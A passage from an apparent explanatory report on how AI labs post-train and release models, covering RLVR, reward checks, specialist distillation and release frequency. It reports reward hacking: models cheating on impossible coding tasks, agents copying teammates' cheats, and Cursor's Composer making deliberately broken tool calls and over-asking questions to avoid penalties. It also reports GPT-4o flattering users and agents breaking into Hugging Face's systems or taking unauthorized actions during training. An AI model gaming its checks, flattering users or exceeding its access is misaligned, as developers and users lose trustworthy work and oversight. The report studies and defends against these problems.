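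Telling models not to cheat helps, but not with every model. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but warnings made four models cheat more. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. Models also cheat on realistic tasks, and *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes them exploiting the test set-up when asked to make code faster.

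Some apparent cheating comes from unclear wording. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test of a model's "ability" at chess in which OpenAI's Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but rewriting an ambiguous instruction takes almost no effort.

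Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Developers who train teams of agents should therefore delete detected cheats from any shared record, since marking them as rejected may not stop other agents from copying them.

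All these figures describe finished models. During training, an exploitable check would reward the cheats and make them more frequent.

### The hidden-costs critique

A higher score may not mean a better model, even when the model doesn't exploit a flaw in the check. In a 2025 position paper, Tu and colleagues trace overstated RLVR gains to unequal testing budgets, contaminated test sets and changes in when a model answers rather than abstains.

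They reran published models with the same prompts, the same checker and 32 single attempts per problem. These are some of the results on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | Reported score | Score in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

The reported score was higher than the rerun score for six of the seven models rerun on this exam, and the average difference across all seven was 5.2 points. On some other tests, the rerun score was higher. The reruns show that published scores depend heavily on the testing method, but they don't measure how much each model gained over its base model, which may have changed by more or less than these scores did.

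Tu and colleagues tested for contamination by showing models the first 80% of each problem and having them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems but none from the newer 2025 AIME. A Llama 3 model scored 2.8% and zero. The AIME is harder, which may explain part of the drop, but a model that can complete and answer a problem from only part of its text has probably seen it before. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage on a set of factual questions.

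The evidence on calibration is more mixed. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, and a version trained by reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0% and calibration error rose from 0.598 to 0.684. But supervised fine-tuning raised the error slightly more, to 0.692, and DeepSeek-R1 had a lower error than DeepSeek-V3 (0.317 versus 0.496). Tu and colleagues acknowledge that worse calibration is neither inevitable with RLVR nor specific to it.

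They propose a minimum standard for reporting gains:

- Give both models the same number of attempts, show how accuracy changes with that number, and repeat the test with at least three random seeds.
- Report unanswered questions and calibration, and compare accuracy on the questions both models attempted. If an LLM judge does the scoring, test whether rewording its prompt changes the result.
- Screen the test set for contamination and include at least one set that shows no sign of it.

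A lab needs the same controls when it compares a new checkpoint with the last release. Tu and colleagues found that random seeds and settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points. A revision that gains 3 points on one run may therefore be no better than the last release, and the lab needs more tests to find out.

### Accepting a new check

A developer can catch many of these problems before training begins. The following procedure assumes a batch of 2,000 coding tasks and a team of 20 engineers. The repair time of about two hours per task comes from Dan and colleagues' repair of SWE-Bench Pro, and the other times are rough guesses.

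1. **Blind human solve.** An engineer who hasn't seen the tests or the reference solution attempts the task with only what the model will get. If a sound solution fails, the check probably requires something the instructions don't mention. At a day per task, ten engineers can do a sample of 50 in a week.
2. **Attempts to cheat.** The team submits empty, special-cased and deliberately damaged solutions, and tells an AI agent to pass without doing the task. The Gaia2 researchers automated part of this by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that they knew would keep or break correctness, then running the check on the results. The attempts can run overnight, but investigating them and repairing the checks might take half a week.
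3. **Hidden tests.** Engineers write additional tests that the model can't see. At two hours per task, the full batch would take the team five weeks. If the engineers write tests by hand for only the 400 riskiest tasks, it takes one.
4. **Reading passing rollouts.** The current model attempts the tasks, and people read a sample of the attempts that passed. This takes a day or two, and the team should repeat it during training.
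5. **A held-out measure.** The developer sets aside a test that never affects the reward or the choice of tasks, and runs it on each checkpoint. If the reward rises while this score falls, the team stops and looks for a loophole. The test takes time to build once, then runs alongside training.

Reading only the rollouts that pass makes the fourth step much more efficient. In the earlier example, cheats made up 1% of all rollouts but 9% of passing ones. A random sample of 30 rollouts would contain no cheats 74% of the time, compared with 6% for a random sample of 30 passing rollouts.

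Hidden tests still determine the reward, so over millions of rollouts the model can learn to exploit their gaps too. The held-out measure doesn't affect the reward, so the model doesn't learn from it, but the measure has to be large enough to trust. Verma describes a 36-question evaluation whose rankings changed when it grew to 500 questions. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4 with 500.

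Done one after another, the first four steps take about three weeks. That is enough to cancel the time saved by dropping a six-week labelling contract for a four-week RLVR run, unless the work overlaps with other training. Skipping the procedure can cost more. If a loophole ruins a four-week run, a week of checking pays for itself in time when it lowers the chance of that happening by at least 25 percentage points. (A lab that can go back to a good checkpoint loses less than the full run, so it needs a larger reduction.)

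An accepted check can also become unsafe later without any change to its code. When Cursor restricted access to history and the web on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while the later Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1. The loophole was available to both models, but the newer one used it far more. A developer that reuses old tasks should therefore try again to cheat the checks, and read passing rollouts again, with each new model. This adds about a week to the revision cycle if no steps overlap.

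## From a training run to a shipped revision

When a training run ends, the lab has a better checkpoint, but its users still have the old model. The lab may need to combine the checkpoint with other teams' work, and it has to test the result and decide whether to release it.

### Many releases from one base model

A base model is a set of saved weights, so a lab can copy it and post-train it as often as it likes. Each revision can start from the base model or from the last release, without repeating pretraining. Starting from the last release takes less training, but the new model inherits its faults, including any tasks it can no longer solve.

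DeepSeek built at least six releases on V3's pretraining in about a year. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked together on the open Olmo models, go through the sequence in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*:

| Release | Date | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
| R1 | January 2025 | Several stages, with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning at the centre |
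| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Largely the same recipe as V3 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Largely the same recipe as R1 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | One model that can answer with or without long reasoning |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Six specialists, combined by fine-tuning, then one mixed reinforcement learning run |

(For V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek also did some further pretraining on V3's weights, but it didn't start again from nothing.)

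DeepSeek's updates that kept an existing recipe came within four months of the model they replaced. Changing the recipe took longer. Lambert says the R1 approach took about a year to develop into the one behind V3.2. This sequence can't show that verifiable rewards made DeepSeek faster, because V3 already used them. Lambert describes V3's recipe as remarkably similar to Tülu 3's.

The Allen Institute for AI had a similar experience. It published Tülu 3 in November 2024 and Olmo 2, a new base model with the same post-training, a month later. Lambert explained on Interconnects, "We just applied the recipe." Olmo 3, which added reasoning, took until November 2025. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both used RLVR, so the difference in speed came from how much the team still had to work out.

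A lab can ship a revision without having pretrained the base model. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and it kept selecting and creating harder ones during the run because the model had begun to solve most of the old ones.

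One way to make such tasks is to have an agent delete a feature from a working codebase with many tests. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the tests for it provide the reward. The method needs few resources, but it leaves traces of the deleted code. Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a software interface.

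Composer 2.5's training also included continued pretraining, so reusing a base model can still involve more pretraining. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, so it evidently expects the current base to become a limit.

### Specialists trained in parallel

When a lab trains one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks together, improving one skill eventually starts to weaken others. Training on them in sequence means that each domain's team has to wait for the previous team to finish. In 2026, many labs trained a separate specialist model for each domain and then trained a single model to match them all.

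The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced the version of this that several labs have since adopted, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). It works as follows:

1. The lab fine-tunes a base model to get a common starting point.
2. Each team trains its own copy with rewards suited to its domain. These copies are the teachers.
3. The model that will be released, called the student, writes answers to prompts from every domain.
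4. The system sends each answer to the teacher for that domain. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. It calculates how probable it finds each token the student wrote.
5. Training makes a token more probable if the teacher rates it higher than the student did, and less probable if the teacher rates it lower.

In the simplest form, the training signal for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

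where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 50%. If the teacher gives it 80%, the signal is +0.47, and if the teacher gives it 10%, the signal is −1.61. Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own score, which is why distillation can transfer a skill with far fewer rollouts than it took to learn.

According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only for the one the student chose. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve teachers and a 250-billion-parameter model. Since each prompt goes to just one teacher, adding teachers doesn't increase the amount of scoring, though the lab still has to store them all and load them when needed.

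Cursor uses this kind of training signal without any specialists. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake during a long rollout, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point. If the model had called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint could be a list of the available tools. The model with the hint then served as the teacher for the model without it. This corrected one step in a rollout that might have contained hundreds.

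#### How much survives the merge

*MOPD* (2026) reports that the merged MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra matched its teachers less closely. On Interconnects, Timbers noted a gap between the merged model and its teachers on most tests, though not a huge one.

NVIDIA also found that it couldn't simply merge teachers that had gone through very different training. It says this is because a student fine-tuned on different data writes answers unlike the teacher's, so the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to them. NVIDIA ran into this because it had developed the teachers and the student in parallel.

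In one experiment in *MOPD*, the researchers replaced their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B, a stronger model that didn't share the student's origin. With one form of the training signal, scores on two of the five benchmarks were 46 and 52, down from 51 and 65 with the original teacher. With another form, training collapsed after about 18 steps, and both scores were below 1.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a later model. NVIDIA first trained the student with reinforcement learning for 120 steps, then branched every teacher from that checkpoint. In the second of two merging stages, it also capped the penalty on any one token at about 0.22 so that a single strong disagreement couldn't destabilise the model.

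#### How long one improvement waits for the others

Suppose a lab wants to improve a model's mathematics, code and computer use. Training takes two weeks for mathematics, three for code and five for computer use, and a merge takes one week. The table shows when each improvement would be ready for testing.

| Improvement | One after another, in this order | In parallel, with one merge at the end | In parallel, with a merge whenever a specialist is ready |
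|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Week 2 | Week 6 | Week 3 |
| Code | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 4 |
| Computer use | Week 10 | Week 6 | Week 6 |

Parallel training gets the whole set ready in six weeks instead of ten, but if the lab merges only once, the mathematics team waits four weeks after finishing. Merging more often removes most of that delay, but the lab then has to test three merged models, because any merge could damage a skill that nobody meant to change.

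The calculation assumes enough GPUs to train all three specialists at full speed. If the teams share a fixed number of machines, each run takes longer and parallel training saves less time, but people can still work without waiting for one another. Timbers and Lambert think this independence is much of the appeal of parallel training. They say on Interconnects that Olmo 3's recipe was simpler partly because their institute could coordinate only a limited number of separate lines of work.

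Some steps still have to wait for others. The specialists are all trained from a common starting point, so changing the general fine-tuning data may mean retraining them all. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes repeated rounds of merging, and Lambert says NVIDIA found it better to add some teachers after others. Timbers recalls a paper that recommends distilling from a teacher's intermediate checkpoints in order, for example at steps 250 and 500 before step 1,000, so that the student never has to change too much at once.

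Labs don't have to use this method. Microsoft trained three specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1 and combined them by fine-tuning a single model on their answers. The published training recipe for GLM-5 starts with reasoning, then moves to agent skills and then to general skills.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

The fastest documented revision cycle doesn't depend on programmatic checks for its reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how Cursor trains its coding agent on the behaviour of its users. The company first used the method on Tab, its model for suggesting edits, and then on Composer:

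1. People use the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software records how they respond to it.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It updates all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it puts the checkpoint into service and starts again.

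The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The speed also helps the training, because the data comes from the version being trained or one very close to it. Older data would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that had stopped helping.

Jackson and colleagues want real sessions because a simulation can reproduce a computer far more accurately than it can reproduce the person using it. Real sessions are noisy, however. A user may abandon a good edit because the plan changed, for example, so each update needs a very large batch of sessions to make progress.

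Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the improved model, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't say how many five-hour cycles the improvement took.

Gains of this size are hard to measure in a single cycle. If users keep 80% of edits, an A/B test needs roughly 7,700 edits per version to reliably detect a relative rise of 2.28%. A gain a tenth as large would need about 770,000. Most checkpoints probably ship because they pass the regression tests, and the evidence of improvement accumulates over many releases.

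#### Two reward hacks

Composer learned to exploit the reward in at least two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer solves 20% of the time, a genuine attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an attempt discarded for a broken call gets no penalty. Breaking the call therefore gives a better average score on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

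The second hack was harder to recognise as a fault because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward didn't discourage asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

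Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are less likely to go unchallenged with real users, because people with work to do will complain, whereas in a simulated environment a model that cheats just gets a higher score. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which users can see, but less convincing for a flaw that neither the user nor the company's monitoring detects.

Cursor's loop shows that fast revision doesn't require RLVR. A lab can get a steady supply of rewards from its users without writing automated checks or commissioning preference labels. But Cursor applied the method to a model that already worked well, and the company says simulated coding environments are still the main way to train such models. The method also needs enough users to generate billions of tokens every few hours, and a product in which people react quickly. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of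 suggesting an edit. If agents work alone for several hours before anyone looks at their work, feedback will come later and less often, though each judgement should be more informative.

### Testing and the decision to release

Automated regression tests fit inside Cursor's five hours, but interpreting the results can take longer. If a lab runs 40 benchmarks and each has a 5% chance of showing a false drop, the chance of at least one false drop is 87%. The lab then has to repeat tests, or accept small drops and risk missing a real one.

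A model can do well on such tests and still be unfit to release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests and a small A/B test had looked good, and the company released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

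Safety testing takes longer because people have to search for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

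In the same report, former staff said that OpenAI sometimes ran safety tests on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released. OpenAI answered that the two were basically identical. A lab that changes its model every few hours has to rely on this kind of argument constantly, because human testers could not examine each version from scratch. A five-hour loop would produce about 134 new checkpoints during a four-week safety review.

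Even if testing takes four weeks, a lab can still release weekly if reviews can overlap and a new version enters review each week. Each version would be four weeks old at release, and the lab would need enough testers to run four reviews at once, so the number of testers can also limit how often it releases.

By 2026, the leading labs were lengthening some of these steps. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun to release some models to selected partners first, and both were going through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public.

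Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. With this access, they could start work before a model is finished, which might make testing more thorough without adding much time at the end.

Labs don't always decide alone whether a model is available. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

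The reports suggest that OpenAI cut testing sharply between 2023 and 2025, and that both labs delayed some of their most capable models in 2026. But they don't provide a consistent record of testing times, and they don't connect either change to how the models were rewarded. A shorter test period can make releases more frequent under either RLHF or RLVR.

However, training agents in realistic environments has caused delays that labelling chat answers never did. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks after incidents of its own. Anthropic used the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.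 By September most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

### Deliberate delays at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out further delays in an essay that mainly proposes legislation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They apply at different points in a model's development:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
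- It held back the full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until its misuse classifiers improve. These are programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of future ones.

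Only the pause on general releases directly keeps a finished model from the public. Anthropic had models ready to launch but judged that the classifiers did not meet the standard more capable models require, so faster training couldn't have brought those launches forward.

The pretraining delay has less effect on revisions in the short run, because a lab can keep post-training its existing base model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because research continues during it. Both can be right, since Amodei is measuring the delay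 against competitors and Lifland against overall progress.

Anthropic can release the new model and use it for safety research during the 14-day wait. The wait slows the next model only to the extent that building it requires the new one. In the extreme case where each revision takes eight weeks and no work on it can begin without the previous model, a 14-day wait would reduce revisions from 6.5 to 5.2 a year. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would reduce them to between 2.5 and 3.1. In practice the effect would be smaller, because an older model can do much of the work and revisions that don't advance the frontier are exempt.

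Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. He assumes six more generations of models before humans lose control, for a total delay of 84 days (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to commercial pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

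Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work with no end date, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Most had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning or running the models, and more than 100 others were following from the teams that build its models. With fewer people to write tasks, repair checks and run experiments, revisions could slow down even after the formal delays end.

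## Whether labs release models more often, and how far verifiable rewards explain it

The leading AI labs release models more often than they did in 2023, but published counts differ on how much more often and on when the increase happened. The timing matters because RLVR can't explain an increase that happened before labs used it widely.

### Counting releases

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven labs released between March 2023 and July 2026. Counting all seven labs together, the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

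Pooled figures like these exaggerate how much each lab has sped up. Two labs that each release a model every 60 days together average one every 30 days. If two more labs join at the same pace, the average gap falls to 15 days, though no lab has become faster. Segreto points out this effect and also gives the gaps between releases for individual labs.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting only major versions from five labs and excluding point releases (smaller updates to an existing version). The table compares the two counts for the labs that release most often.

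| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in 2024 (Segreto) | 116 days | 103 days |
| Average gap in 2025 (Segreto) | 55 days | 52 days |
| Average gap in 2026, to mid-July (Segreto) | 29 days | 35 days |
| Releases a year at the 2026 pace | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Major versions in the year to June 2026 (SwiftAlerts) | 6 | 5 |

SwiftAlerts counted four major versions from Google in that year, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta. It concludes that only Anthropic and OpenAI have been speeding up their releases.

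The investment firm ARK found that the median gap between releases across labs was 37.5 days in 2023, 13.5 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 11 in early 2026. By that measure, releases became almost three times as frequent between 2023 and 2024, but only about 20% more frequent after that. In Segreto's pooled figures, they became about 30% more frequent by 2024, then more than three times as frequent by 2026. Most of the change therefore came before RLVR spread in ARK's data but afterward in Segreto's, since OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025.

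### Why the counts differ

The two counts may disagree partly because one uses a median and the other an average. Suppose five releases come 5, 10, 15 and 90 days apart. The average gap is 30 days and the median is 12.5, close to the two published figures for 2024. Long quiet spells have little effect on a median, so it falls when labs release models in bursts. The counts could also disagree because they cover different labs or models.

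The two counts also differ because SwiftAlerts' yearly figure covers the four quarters to June 2026, while Segreto's latest gaps cover only 2026, when releases were more frequent. Half a year at Segreto's 2025 pace and half at the 2026 pace would give Anthropic 9.6 releases and OpenAI 8.7. The mismatch in periods accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two counts for Anthropic and about a third for OpenAI.

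Most of the remaining difference between the two counts probably comes from how they define a release. SwiftAlerts says it leaves out point releases, but its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so even a strict count involves judgement. The two counts also disagree about Google. SwiftAlerts found a burst of releases in the second quarter of 2026, while Segreto found that Google's average gap between releases was longer in 2026 than in 2025.

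Leaving out point releases is a serious drawback for judging the effect of RLVR. DeepSeek made six releases from V3 to V3.2, all built on one round of pretraining. Two were major versions (V3 and R1) and four were point releases, where cheaper post-training would mainly show up. SwiftAlerts' finding that DeepSeek kept a steady pace is therefore weak evidence of how often the company revised its models.

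All three counts cover public models only. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that a lab can already be using a new model internally while the public still has the previous generation. When the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's progress in 2026, it dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most employees. A count based on those dates would better measure how fast Anthropic produces usable models, but no such count is public.

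### More releases from slower revisions

A lab can release models more often even if each revision takes longer, as long as it works on more of them at once. If a lab always has $N$ revisions under way, evenly spaced, and each takes $T$ weeks from start to release, then

$$\text{releases per year} = \frac{52\,N}{T}$$

| Revisions under way at once | Weeks per revision | Releases a year | Gap between releases |
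|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4.3 | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 12 | 8.7 | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 4 weeks |
| 1 | 4 | 13 | 4 weeks |

The last two labs have the same release count, averaging one model every four weeks. One has cut its revision cycle from 12 weeks to 4. The other has let its cycle grow from 12 weeks to 16, but has hired enough people and bought enough computing power to run four revisions at once.

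DeepSeek is a small real example. In early 2025 it maintained two lines of models, releasing V3-0324 about three months after V3 and R1-0528 about four months after R1. Because the lines overlapped, DeepSeek released a model about every seven weeks, roughly twice as often as it updated either line.

To maintain its 29-day gap between releases in 2026, Anthropic would need about two revisions under way at a time if each took eight weeks, and about four if each took 16. Outsiders can't tell which is closer because labs seldom say when they began work on a model.

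RLVR could affect both how long a revision takes and how much work a lab does in parallel. It shortens a revision if the lab no longer waits for labels, and lengthens it if training runs for weeks on slow agent tasks. It may also make parallel work easier, because a team with its own tasks and checks can train a specialist model without competing for labellers. Labs could therefore release models more often even if RLVR made each revision slower.

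### Did releases rise after labs adopted RLVR?

If RLVR made labs release models more often, each lab's releases should have become more frequent after it adopted RLVR. Labs should also be releasing more revisions of the same base model, and models should have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check the results.

OpenAI's average gap between model releases halved from 2024 to 2025. This fits the first prediction, since most of 2024 came before o1 and all of 2025 came after it. Anthropic's average gap also halved between those years.

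Much of the industry took up RLVR after January 2025, but SwiftAlerts found that Google's release rate stayed flat through that year, and Meta released no frontier model after Llama 4 in April. RLVR therefore can't by itself explain why Anthropic and OpenAI sped up while Google and Meta didn't. It might still have been necessary for the increase at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google and Meta might have had other problems to solve.

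If releases were already coming almost three times as often in 2024 as in 2023, as ARK's figures suggest, something other than RLVR caused most of the overall increase. New labs entering the market are an obvious possible cause, since ARK pooled releases across labs.

### Release frequency and capability growth

A lab that releases twice as many models, each with half the improvement, has not made faster progress. To separate release frequency from progress, researchers need a measure of capability that covers many models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic maintains its own version, AECI.

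METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On AECI alone, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

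The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A rough calculation shows how the growth in Anthropic's releases relates to the growth in capability. In a re-analysis of METR's graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, uses a recent trend of 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. Multiplying each trend by Segreto's average gap gives the improvement per release:

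| Year | AECI points a year | Average gap between releases | AECI points per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 15 | 116 days | About 5 |
| 2025 | About 15 | 55 days | About 2.3 |
| 2026 | About 29 | 29 days | About 2.3 |

Anthropic released models twice as often in 2025 as in 2024, but capability grew no faster, so each release was a smaller step. Releases became almost twice as frequent again in 2026, and each was as large a step as in 2025. This suggests that about half of the nearly fourfold increase since 2024 (one of the two doublings) came from dividing the same progress into smaller releases.

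The numbers are approximate. METR's trend includes unreleased models and changed direction in October 2025 rather than at the end of the year. Its confidence interval is consistent with a 2025 step of 1.6 to 2.9 points. But the error would have to be large for progress to have sped up along with releases in 2025, because METR's baseline is steady growth across that whole period.

### Revisions on unchanged base models

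Labs have released several models from the same base model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and its successors. Newly published data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, shows how much such revisions can improve a model.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss figures and suggested that labs use them to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage of training adds. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the examples:

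| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than any of the others but gained only ten points over GPT-4o. At Anthropic, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. (Each lab measures loss on its own code, so the figures from one lab can't be set against those from another.)

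An improvement of 7 or 15 points is easily large enough to justify a release. RLVR could therefore lead labs to release models more often, even if each revision took just as long, by giving them more improvements worth releasing between rounds of pretraining. This explanation seems more convincing than the time saved on labelling, because the gains appear in the labs' own data.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the contribution for open models. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted the equation

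$$\text{ECI} = a + b \log(\text{perplexity of the base model}) + c \times \text{release date}$$

The constant $c$, the yearly improvement among models with equally good base models, was 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) did not depend on better pretraining.

RLVR's share must be smaller than that half, because $c$ also covers better fine-tuning data, distillation and letting models reason for longer. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

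The data on unchanged base models fit the RLVR explanation well but don't rule out other causes. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 on human labels, so repeated revision of one base model predates RLVR. The improvements on mathematics and code are larger now.

Repeated training on one base can also produce versions that are never released. Two unreleased models in METR's graph have the same dates as public Claude models, and dprkay infers that they are other checkpoints from the same pretraining. Each differs from its public counterpart by 1.6 or 1.7 AECI points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If dprkay is right, Anthropic had more usable versions than it released.

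### Faster gains where checks exist

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of capability. The researchers fitted several curves to early results and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

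More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. If a graph has one point for each record-breaking model, a period with many releases contributes more points and influences the curve more. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with a value for every day, drawing straight lines between records. The main conclusions did not change, so the acceleration isn't just a result of labs releasing more models.

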